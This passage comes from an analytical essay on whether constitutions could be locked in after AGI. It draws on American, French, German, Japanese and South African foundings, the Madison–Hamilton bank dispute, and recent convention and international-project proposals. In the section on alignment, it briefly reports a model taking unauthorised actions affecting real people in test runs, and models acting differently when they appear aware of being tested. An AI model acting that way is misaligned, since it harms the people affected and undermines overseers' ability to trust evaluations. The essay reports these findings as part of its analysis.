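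Both sides would accept an equal split only while *p* is between about 8% and 92%. Waiting reduces the average gains from a deal, even if one side is already ahead. Suppose the American chance of winning is 90% and news will soon move it to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. The average amount left to share falls from 6,016 to about 4,570. Once the winner is certain, the two sides have nothing left to trade.

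The result depends heavily on how much the two governments dislike risk. If each valued 10,000 units at twice 5,000, the gamble would be worth about as much as the equal split, and neither would gain from a deal. Even if both governments were overconfident and put their own chance of winning at 90%, a deal would still be possible, because each would accept 3,981 units. If both were 95% sure, no deal would be possible, because their minimum demands would add up to more than 12,000.

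The example also leaves out everyone outside the deal. Forethought's general case for such deals is that the parties gain and nobody else is hurt, but two powers that divided most future resources between them would decide what was left for the rest of the world. The American founders' bargain over slavery likewise left out the enslaved people it harmed.

### The case for waiting

The more common view is that people should put off lasting decisions about the world after AGI until they understand it better, because they can only agree terms for outcomes they foresee. Forethought takes this worry seriously and cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave privatisation vouchers to all citizens. Most people had little experience of shares and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

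Forethought therefore suggests safeguards, such as tests of whether the parties understand a deal, limits on how much of their future resources they can commit (perhaps 10% for individuals), and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them. A deal could also have a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one party is much stronger when the deal comes up for renewal, it can demand better terms, and both parties may race to be the stronger one. In 1791, Frochot had the same worry about fixed dates.

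Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on Forethought's forum summary *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed fixing only the general principles of a deal and trusting wiser people to interpret them fairly later. South Africa's Constitutional Principles worked similarly, but a court enforced them. Two rival powers would have no such court, and a deal made before AGI might have to hold after one of them became strong enough to ignore it.

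The arguments for acting early and for waiting apply to different questions. Rivals can agree more easily on how to divide power while they are uncertain who will win, and that uncertainty will not last, which is a reason to settle the division early. Ignorance about what is valuable, or what rights digital minds should have, is a reason to leave those matters open. Forethought mentions that early deals could be limited to who owns resources, without settling how the owners may use them. But owners usually have a large say in later rules, so even a deal limited to ownership would influence how resources may be used.

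## Could a constitution enforced by AI fix more than any of these did?

All the tools founders have used to bind their successors depend on later people. An unamendable clause, for example, works only if judges apply it and officials and soldiers obey the judges. Some writers on the long-term future think that AGI could do these jobs instead and that a constitution might then last for millions of years.

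### How it would work

MacAskill's essay for Forethought sets out the argument in four steps, drawing on the longer case in *AGI and Lock-in*. He starts with a country, company or coalition that is militarily dominant and wants to make a constitution permanent. (This would be a set of rules for a society, unlike the "constitutions" that AI companies write to govern their own models.)

The dominant power would first align an AGI to the constitution, so that it understood the rules and aimed to enforce them. The AGI could also discuss hypothetical cases with the founders at length, which would give it a far fuller record of their views than the text alone.

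The founders would then give the AGI the means to enforce the rules. It might run the government itself, or the founders could design every military and police robot to obey the constitution, consult the AGI when the rules were unclear, and stop anyone from building disloyal robots.

The third step is to store copies of the AGI in many places. A trained AI system is a long list of numbers, so it can be copied exactly, and errors in one copy can be corrected by comparing it with the others. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of having a particular bit wrong. The majority value among three copies is then wrong about three times in 10,000, and among five copies about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that one earthquake or attack cannot reach them all.

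Finally, the institution would consult the original. A governing AI has to keep learning about the world, and its values might shift as it learns, as people's do. In a hard case, or if a working system's values seemed to have drifted, the institution could start an unused copy of the original and ask it to decide. It could also start several copies, tell them the facts in different orders and compare their answers. MacAskill likens this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court, and his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, adds that their views would be decisive.

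Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not predict that anyone will build such an institution. They are more confident that it could store information and defend itself than that its AI systems would start out aligned and stay that way.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Founders would not need a permanent mechanism from the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who will very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

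Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders have a 95% chance of surviving each stretch. Their chance of surviving ten stretches, or 10,230 years, is then about 60%. If the chance of failure also halves with each stretch, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely. Even in the first case, their yearly risk has to halve with each stretch, because each is twice as long as the last. The risk that a constitution will end does decline with age, but nothing in the historical record suggests that it keeps halving. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on new technology making leaders steadily better at holding power.

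He suggests that the American founders may have shaped the very long run. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values survived and gained influence in modified but recognisable form. If the United States is the first to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the order that follows includes AI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders will have steered the distant future in a direction they would have preferred.

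MacAskill offers this only as a possibility. Even if it happened, the American founders would deserve only part of the credit. The values that AI enforced would presumably include racial equality and votes for women, which later Americans had to fight for. Liberal values also grew strong in Britain, which has no single written constitution, so they might have done well without the US Constitution. And the people who wrote the AI-enforced version would have had far more say over its contents than anyone at the Philadelphia convention.

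### What loosened the earlier settlements

AI enforcement would remove some of the things that changed past settlements, but not all of them.

| What loosened the settlement | Example | Would AI enforcement remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Madison, the last surviving Philadelphia delegate, died in 1836 | Yes, because stored copies do not age |
| Reinterpretation | Japan's cabinet reread Article 9 in 2014 | Largely, if the original can judge new cases |
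| Disobedient officials | About half of French parish priests, by then on the state payroll, refused the oath of loyalty | Yes, wherever loyal machines do the work |
| Popular revolt | Parisians stormed the king's palace in 1792 | Yes, if the machines are much stronger than the population |
| War | The American Civil War ended slavery | Civil war, probably; foreign war, only if no strong rival remains |
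| New technology | The cotton gin made slavery more profitable and helped upset the balance between North and South | Only partly, until there is little left to invent |

*AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes between rebellions that need help from a regime's own soldiers and officials and rebellions strong enough to succeed without it. Loyal machines would rule out the first kind. In August 1792, for example, many of the guardsmen defending the palace joined the attackers, which robots loyal to the constitution would not have done. The second kind could succeed only if the population were able to defeat the machines.

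The table leaves out lawful amendment because founders could choose to allow it, although amendment has changed Germany's Basic Law more than anything else has. If AI enforcement worked as described, it would still remove more causes of change than any founders have.

### Madison against Hamilton

Madison and Hamilton are awkward choices to consult about what the constitution means. Both had been delegates at Philadelphia, and together they wrote most of *The Federalist*, a series of essays defending the constitution. Yet less than four years after the convention, they disagreed about whether the clause on "necessary and proper" laws let Congress charter a national bank.

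In his *Speech on the Bank Bill* of 2 February 1791, Madison told the House of Representatives that the clause covered only direct means of using a power the constitution lists, such as borrowing money. The bill, he said, "does not borrow a shilling". He warned that if Congress could build one remote implication on another, it could eventually legislate on any subject. Hamilton replied three weeks later in his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank* that "necessary" often means no more than useful, and that a law was valid if it had an obvious relation to a listed power and the constitution did not forbid it.

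Madison's earlier writings did not settle the matter either. According to Financial History (2015), the congressman Elias Boudinot read aloud from one of Madison's own *Federalist* essays to support the bank. The House passed the bill by almost two to one.

Asking what the convention had intended did not help either. Jefferson, then secretary of state, relied on the delegates' vote against Madison's motion on corporations. Hamilton replied that there were "very different accounts" of that vote. Some people said the motion covered only canals, others that it covered banks or corporations of every kind. Some said the delegates had opposed the power, while others said they had thought it unnecessary to mention and had not wanted to give critics of the constitution something else to attack.

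Neither man thought the founders' opinions should be decisive anyway. Hamilton wrote that one should look for their intention "in the instrument itself". Madison, in his *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty* (1796), said that the convention's view could never be "the oracular guide" to the constitution, which had been only a draft until the states ratified it. If he could be consulted, Madison might therefore refer the question to the ratifying conventions, which had more than a thousand members in total and, as he admitted, unreliable records. In *Were the Founders Themselves Originalists?* (2023), McGinnis uses the bank debate to argue that the founding generation did practise originalism. If he is right, Madison and Hamilton used the same method and still reached opposite answers about the bank.

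Madison later changed his position. As president, he signed a bill for a second national bank in 1816. In an 1831 letter, *Mr. Madison to Mr. Ingersoll*, he explained that twenty years of practice, accepted by Congress, the states and the public, should outweigh an individual's opinion of what the text meant. President Andrew Jackson disagreed, insisting in his 1832 *Veto of the Bank Bill* that each official must support the constitution "as he understands it". A copy of Madison stored in 1791 would presumably have kept ruling against the bank.

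AI enforcement could still work, because an AI judge could apply one reading consistently whether or not the founders had shared it. But somebody would have to choose which reading to store, and that choice might matter as much as the text. Founders might also find it harder to agree. Some delegates may have left out the power to charter corporations to make ratification easier, and such omissions would help much less if an interpreter could settle every open question immediately.

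### New cases

An AI judge would also face situations that no founder had considered. *AGI and Lock-in* asks how an institution could tell a judge that has drifted from one that has learned something, and suggests three warning signs:

- The judge's conclusion plainly contradicts the original values.
- A less informed copy of the judge hears a fair summary of the reasoning and is sure that it breaks a rule the copy never wanted broken.
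- The conclusion depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the judge heard the arguments.

Madison's change of mind might well have set off the second alarm. In 1791 he told the House that the reasoning behind the bank bill would destroy the government's essential character as one of limited powers. By 1816 he had watched the country accept the bank for two decades. He thought he had good reasons to give way, but his younger self could easily have called it a betrayal.

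The promise of "equal protection of the laws" raises the same problem with higher stakes. The Congress that proposed it in 1866 also supported segregated schools in Washington. If its members had left an AI judge to enforce that promise, the judge might have upheld segregation in 1954 and ever since.

An institution afraid of drift could try to avoid new cases. It could keep its AI systems away from arguments that made copies of them disagree, or stop philosophical and even technological progress altogether. The paper argues that this is feasible and expresses the hope that few institutions would refuse to investigate philosophical questions. But if stagnation is the surest way to make a constitution permanent, founders who want permanence would have to give up much of what might make a long future worth having.

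### Rivals and unreliable enforcers

The argument works best if the enforcer has no rival of similar strength. MacAskill thinks that in a world of several powers, each could still entrench a constitution at home. Two powers could also agree on an AI-enforced treaty, provided each could verify that all the military and police AI in both countries was loyal to the treaty. Verifying this would require much better methods than exist today for identifying an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

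Without such a treaty, a country that stuck to its founding rules might lose to one that adapted. A reader of MacAskill's summary raised a similar worry, asking whether AI institutions with conflicting values would undergo a kind of natural selection. The essay's best answer is that defence might become so much easier than attack that no power could conquer another. MacAskill concedes that earlier periods when defence had the advantage were temporary.

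Alignment is a more immediate obstacle. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that founders would need to solve only a relatively simple version of the problem, because the AI could have roughly human ability and a dominant power could run slow, expensive checks. Recent evidence suggests that developers are still some way from solving it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government test. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a later model's choices in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits.

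The second finding matters because the scheme relies on testing whether later versions are still loyal. Better methods may solve both problems, but founders who act soon after AGI arrives might have to entrust their constitution to a system they cannot fully check.

### What would be lost

Even if the founders solved all these problems, strict enforcement could still cause trouble. Several of the earlier settlements survived because people could bend them. Japanese governments, for example, built armed forces under a clause that seems to forbid them. A strict enforcer might have forced the government to choose between disbanding those forces and amending the constitution, which Japan has never managed to amend.

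Weak enforcement has also limited the harm from bad rules. The American constitution required the return of people who escaped from slavery, but many Northerners hid them, and some states barred their officials from helping slave catchers. An AI enforcing that requirement would have sent back everyone it could find.

An enforcer that does not depend on citizens resembles a permanent occupying army. Occupation can leave citizens without practice in defending their own rules. That would matter little while the enforcer behaved well, since nobody would have to take over from it. But if it behaved badly, citizens could not correct it by striking or refusing to carry out orders.

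The enforcer could also watch people far more closely than any army has. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. It predicts that the price will fall far enough for a dominant institution to assign an AI to watch each person, but adds that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

The best argument for accepting these drawbacks is that the alternative may be worse. If machines replace soldiers and officials, citizens will lose much of their power over rulers, with or without a new constitution. If a president ordered an election cancelled, an AI loyal to the president would help, but one loyal to a constitution could refuse.

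### Rules for changing the rules

Supporters can also reply that a constitution could include a procedure for reflection and change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI would then prevent coups and carry out amendments. This answers much of the complaint about rigidity, and founders could make the procedure permanent while leaving most of the rules open to amendment.

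MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes that the leading country invite all the others to a constitutional convention once there is aligned AI of human ability. ("Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be.) The convention would have one month to write a constitution. If the delegates needed longer, they could adopt temporary rules for a year and then negotiate again. A short period of reflection could therefore lead to a longer one, much as a short period in power leads to a longer one in lock-in escape velocity.

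Jacob Watts objected in a comment on the proposal that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. The risk is real, because whoever holds power under the temporary rules will have an advantage in the next round of talks. South Africa's interim constitution reduced that risk by setting a deadline for the final text and giving a court the power to reject it. A global convention would need similar safeguards.

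Voting is also a weak safeguard if rulers can choose what the voters want. MacAskill thinks most future beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences someone has designed. A government that designed its own electorate could hold free elections forever with no risk of losing.

Founders would also have to get the amendment procedure right the first time, because nobody could get around it later. An easy procedure with regular reviews would lower the stakes but make the constitution less permanent. The Americans of 1787 could correct a bad procedure by ignoring it. An AI enforcing the Articles of Confederation would have had to block the new constitution, because Rhode Island had not agreed to it.

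## Would the conditions for a successful founding exist after AGI?

If nobody could later correct an AI-enforced constitution, much would depend on the circumstances in which its founders met. Several writers have described how people might agree on rules for AGI, in enough detail to compare their plans with the five national cases.

### Four proposals

In MacAskill's fullest plan for a convention, published in January 2026, a panel of experts would use AI benchmarks, investment and economic data to declare when an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would have promised in advance that it would then stop developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) for one month and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons and the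 other questions AGI would raise. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still have the final say. He calls the plan a work in progress and does not currently intend to pursue it.

In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Its board would decide what rules the AGI followed, and a large enough intelligence explosion could then let the project disarm every other power. They therefore favour a project run by a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary agreement. Each member would have a fixed, weighted share of the votes, because "one person, one vote" would let a country take control by creating digital citizens, and "one country, one vote" would give small countries far more power per person than large ones.

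In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a three-tier global consultation. AI companies would first use their chatbots, some of which have about a billion users, to ask people what they want from AI and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months. People would then debate the draft with one another online. Finally, citizens' assemblies in every country, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. No court would enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which governments often break but face some consequences for ignoring.

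Andy Hall is concerned with what would make anyone keep the rules, more than with who writes them. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* he argues that limits on AI developers must be self-enforcing and in place before AGI arrives, because a company that had AGI might be too strong for regulators or competitors to restrain. He points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution for its model Claude, and can rewrite it at any time. As a first step, he suggests an outside board of five to seven members that could delay any release by 90 days.

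### Is a month long enough?

| Founding | First talks | Time spent writing the text | Entry into force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1787 | September 1786, at Annapolis | Just under 4 months | March 1789 | 2 years 6 months |
| France, 1791 | May 1789, at the Estates-General | About 2 years | September 1791 | 2 years 4 months |
| France, 1793 | September 1792, in the Convention | 9 months, with the final version drafted in about a week | Never | None |
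| West Germany, 1949 | July 1948, at Frankfurt | 8 months | May 1949 | Nearly 11 months |
| Japan, 1947 | October 1945, when MacArthur demanded reform | 8 months, with the first draft written in a week | May 1947 | 1 year 7 months |
| South Africa, 1996 | December 1991, at CODESA | 7 months for the interim text and 2 years for the final one | February 1997 | Just over 5 years |
| MacAskill's convention | When AI reaches the threshold | 1 month | Not specified | 1 month plus ratification |

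The quickest of the five that took effect took almost eleven months, and the median is 2 years 4 months. But a small group can write a constitution in a week or two. MacArthur's staff and the group of five Jacobins each took about a week, and the experts at Herrenchiemsee took two. None of these groups included opponents who had to be won over. Where opponents had to agree, as in Philadelphia and South Africa, the work took months or years.

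MacAskill answers that delegates could do most of the drafting beforehand, use AI to help them deliberate, and extend the convention if they ran out of time. Preparation helped in 1787, when the Virginians arrived with a plan. AI might also find compromises that human negotiators would miss. But AI would do little to shorten ratification, which for an American treaty means persuading two-thirds of the Senate.

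Extending the convention could also erode the AI lead of the country that called it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A month's pause fits within that lead, but a pause as long as West Germany's founding would use up nearly all of even a 12-month lead. The United States would therefore be unlikely to wait that long unless China paused too.

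The plan also depends on how fast AI improves. MacAskill concedes that if an intelligence explosion took days or weeks, it could be well under way before the delegates met. He thinks such a fast explosion is very unlikely, and expects one to build up over several months or a few years.

### Could anyone still refuse?

MacAskill sets his threshold early so that rivals could still threaten to steal American models, withhold equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thinks these threats would also give the leader a reason to stop, since a convention would make theft or a pre-emptive attack less likely. This is close to the balance that made agreement possible in South Africa.

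However, a self-enforcing agreement needs that balance to last after everyone has signed. In South Africa, the new government still needed white officials and white-owned businesses, and employers still needed Black workers. After AGI, the leading country might not need anyone else's labour or consent. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) similarly warns that, within countries, AGI could greatly strengthen the state's power to watch and control its citizens.

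MacAskill considers the objection that a treaty would have no force because the United States would soon hold all the power. He replies that Americans might keep their word anyway. That is possible, but a treaty that relied on it would not be self-enforcing. He also suggests that the treaty could require countries to develop AI further together. This is a better answer because a joint project could give weaker members some physical control over the technology.

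Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows how this might work. MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If it is technically feasible, each member would also hold an encrypted part of the trained model, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the members agreed.

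These measures would let the smaller members refuse even if nobody needed their workers or soldiers. They would protect those members only while the United States could not seize or rebuild what it would lose, and half of the data centres would be on its soil. The switches would also be risky if one government could use them alone, because it would have a veto as strong as Rhode Island's under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s.

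The voting rules offer weaker protection than they seem to. The United States would have 52% of the equity, and votes would be proportional to equity. Major decisions, such as what rules the AI must obey, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. But companies could buy up to 23% of the equity without getting votes. If they bought all of it, and only voting equity counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is enough for a two-thirds majority by itself. The only check would then be the requirement that two-thirds of the founding members agree, which MacAskill's draft treaty text leaves out.

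MacAskill and Hadshar also acknowledge that fixed votes could become very disproportionate as populations change. The same thing happened to the American Senate.

Hall's approach faces a similar difficulty. His main example is England after 1688, where the king kept his bargains because Parliament controlled taxation and could credibly threaten to remove him. AI companies today need investors, researchers and chip suppliers, who can demand limits in return. Hall is right that now is the time to demand them. But once a company no longer needs these groups, the limits may stop being self-enforcing, as Ordeshook warned could happen when a constitution's benefits shift. An outside board would then need a government still stronger than the company to enforce its contract.

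### Who would call the convention?

Each of the five countries had someone with the power to call a founding, such as Louis XVI in France or the occupiers in West Germany and Japan. Nobody has comparable authority over the whole world.

MacAskill relies on the United States to call a convention, because its lead in AI would make other countries take the invitation seriously. But they would have reason to distrust a convention in which the host had the final say. Landemore thinks the heads of AI companies may be better placed to start the process, because their products reach more people than any government can. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't end up controlling the process.

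Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, argues that companies should not create their own overseers. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, set up in 2020 to review the platform's content decisions. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. Hall cites the same board as an example of enforcement by a body outside government. Zuckerberg's decision suggests that protecting such a board from dismissal is not enough if the company can change the rules the board applies.

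Stanger proposes that civil society, and public libraries in particular, found and govern an alternative system. Americans trust their libraries, and 9,000 library systems already cooperate without a company in charge. She argues that only an independent founder can write rules that bind the powerful. Most of the national cases are evidence against this. The parties that could have wrecked the American and South African settlements helped to write them, and agreed to limits because they got something in return. Libraries have little to offer a leading AI company that does not want to be bound.

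### Can people left out at the start be included later?

MacAskill and Hadshar's coalition would leave out most of humanity. They argue that the loss would be much smaller than it sounds, because going from one dictator to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. That may be a reasonable way to estimate how many moral views would be heard, but it gives people outside the coalition no reason to accept its decisions. The proposal offers them other reasons, including a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI to violate their countries' sovereignty.

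Landemore's consultation is meant to include far more people, but she admits that the first draft might be based on an unrepresentative part of humanity. AI models would also summarise the answers, and she cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society.

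She replies that every constitutional tradition people now accept began with an exclusion at least as serious. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected those constitutions without declaring them void.

She is right about the history, but the corrections were slow and often depended on leverage that AGI might remove. Slavery in the United States ended in a war in which about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union. American women won a national right to vote only in 1920, after President Woodrow Wilson cited their contribution to the First World War. South Africa's first constitution, in 1910, shut nearly all Black people out of national politics, and it took decades of strikes, revolt and foreign pressure to bring them in. If machines replaced workers and soldiers, excluded people would have much less to withhold.

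Persuasion can succeed without such leverage. Swiss men voted in 1971 to let women vote in national elections, but this was 123 years after the 1848 constitution, and they had refused in 1959. Landemore's reply also has a selection problem, because constitutions that never corrected their exclusions are unlikely to be among the ones people now consider legitimate.

Landemore's proposal is less vulnerable to these objections than a binding settlement would be, because the first draft would lock nothing in and the later tiers could replace it. Starting with public participation also fits Eisenstadt and his colleagues' finding that participation matters most during drafting. But a document that binds nobody would leave open who controls AGI. Landemore hopes that countries and companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint research or chips, but that would require whoever controls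 them to cooperate. Her model, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, was also nonbinding and still took almost two years to write.

### Are treaties a better comparison?

A settlement between countries would lack much of what the national founders had. Each of them dealt with one country, and most inherited working courts, officials and police. West Germany and Japan also had American protection. The Philadelphia convention came closest to an international negotiation, because the states claimed to be sovereign. But the states shared a language and a Congress, and had won a war together. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore also look to international organisations.

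MacAskill compares his convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter he says was "almost wholly written by the US". That exaggerates the American role. Soviet and British officials negotiated the main draft with the Americans at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in 1944. In February 1945, Stalin, Churchill and Roosevelt settled how the great powers' veto would work, and fifty countries then finished the text in San Francisco in two months. The charter took effect in October 1945, fourteen months after the Dumbarton Oaks talks began, so an agreement among many countries can take less time than most national foundings.

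Small countries at San Francisco objected to the veto, but the great powers would not join the United Nations without it. The UN Charter has lasted for 81 years partly because the strongest members can block any action against themselves. A post-AGI settlement on this model might be easy to maintain but fail to restrain whoever led in AI.

The charter also shows that temporary arrangements can persist. It provided for a conference to review its terms, and members were to consider holding one after ten years, but they have never done so.

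Forethought's preferred comparison is Intelsat, an organisation that built and ran a global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States committed to such a system in August 1962 and signed interim agreements with its allies two years later. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members. In return for these favourable terms, it promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took the management of the system away from an American company.

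Intelsat began under a temporary agreement that favoured its strongest member and later adopted a more equal one. MacAskill and Hadshar want their project to do the same. MacAskill's draft treaty likewise calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner.

But in the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Americans also needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies, so they had more to lose by breaking their promise than by keeping it. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows. The United States now depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for advanced chips, but that dependence could end once it had enough chips to build AGI. The permanent agreement would then be due when the other members had the least bargaining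 power. South Africa's interim constitution did bind the party that was gaining power, but it had a court to enforce the bargain.

Intelsat is more like the proposed project than any national constitution is. As a precedent, it supports the plan only if the leader expects to keep needing its partners.

### What governments and companies had agreed by late 2026

No government or leading AI company appears to have committed to a convention by early December 2026. The closest thing to a negotiation between the leading powers was a new dialogue between the United States and China. The two countries agreed in September to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,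 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The headline of Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) calls it a "constitution", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules. Hall calls documents that companies can rewrite at will "memos".

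Anthropic had also slowed down, delaying pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. That is longer than MacAskill's month, but Anthropic made the decision alone, without negotiating with rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. Members of Congress have introduced bills to regulate frontier AI, and he proposes legislation that would require outside testing and limit how fast AI can take over its own development.

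*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026), a reply for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. This would give negotiators more time than MacAskill's month, but the United States would have to stop before it knew whether China would agree.
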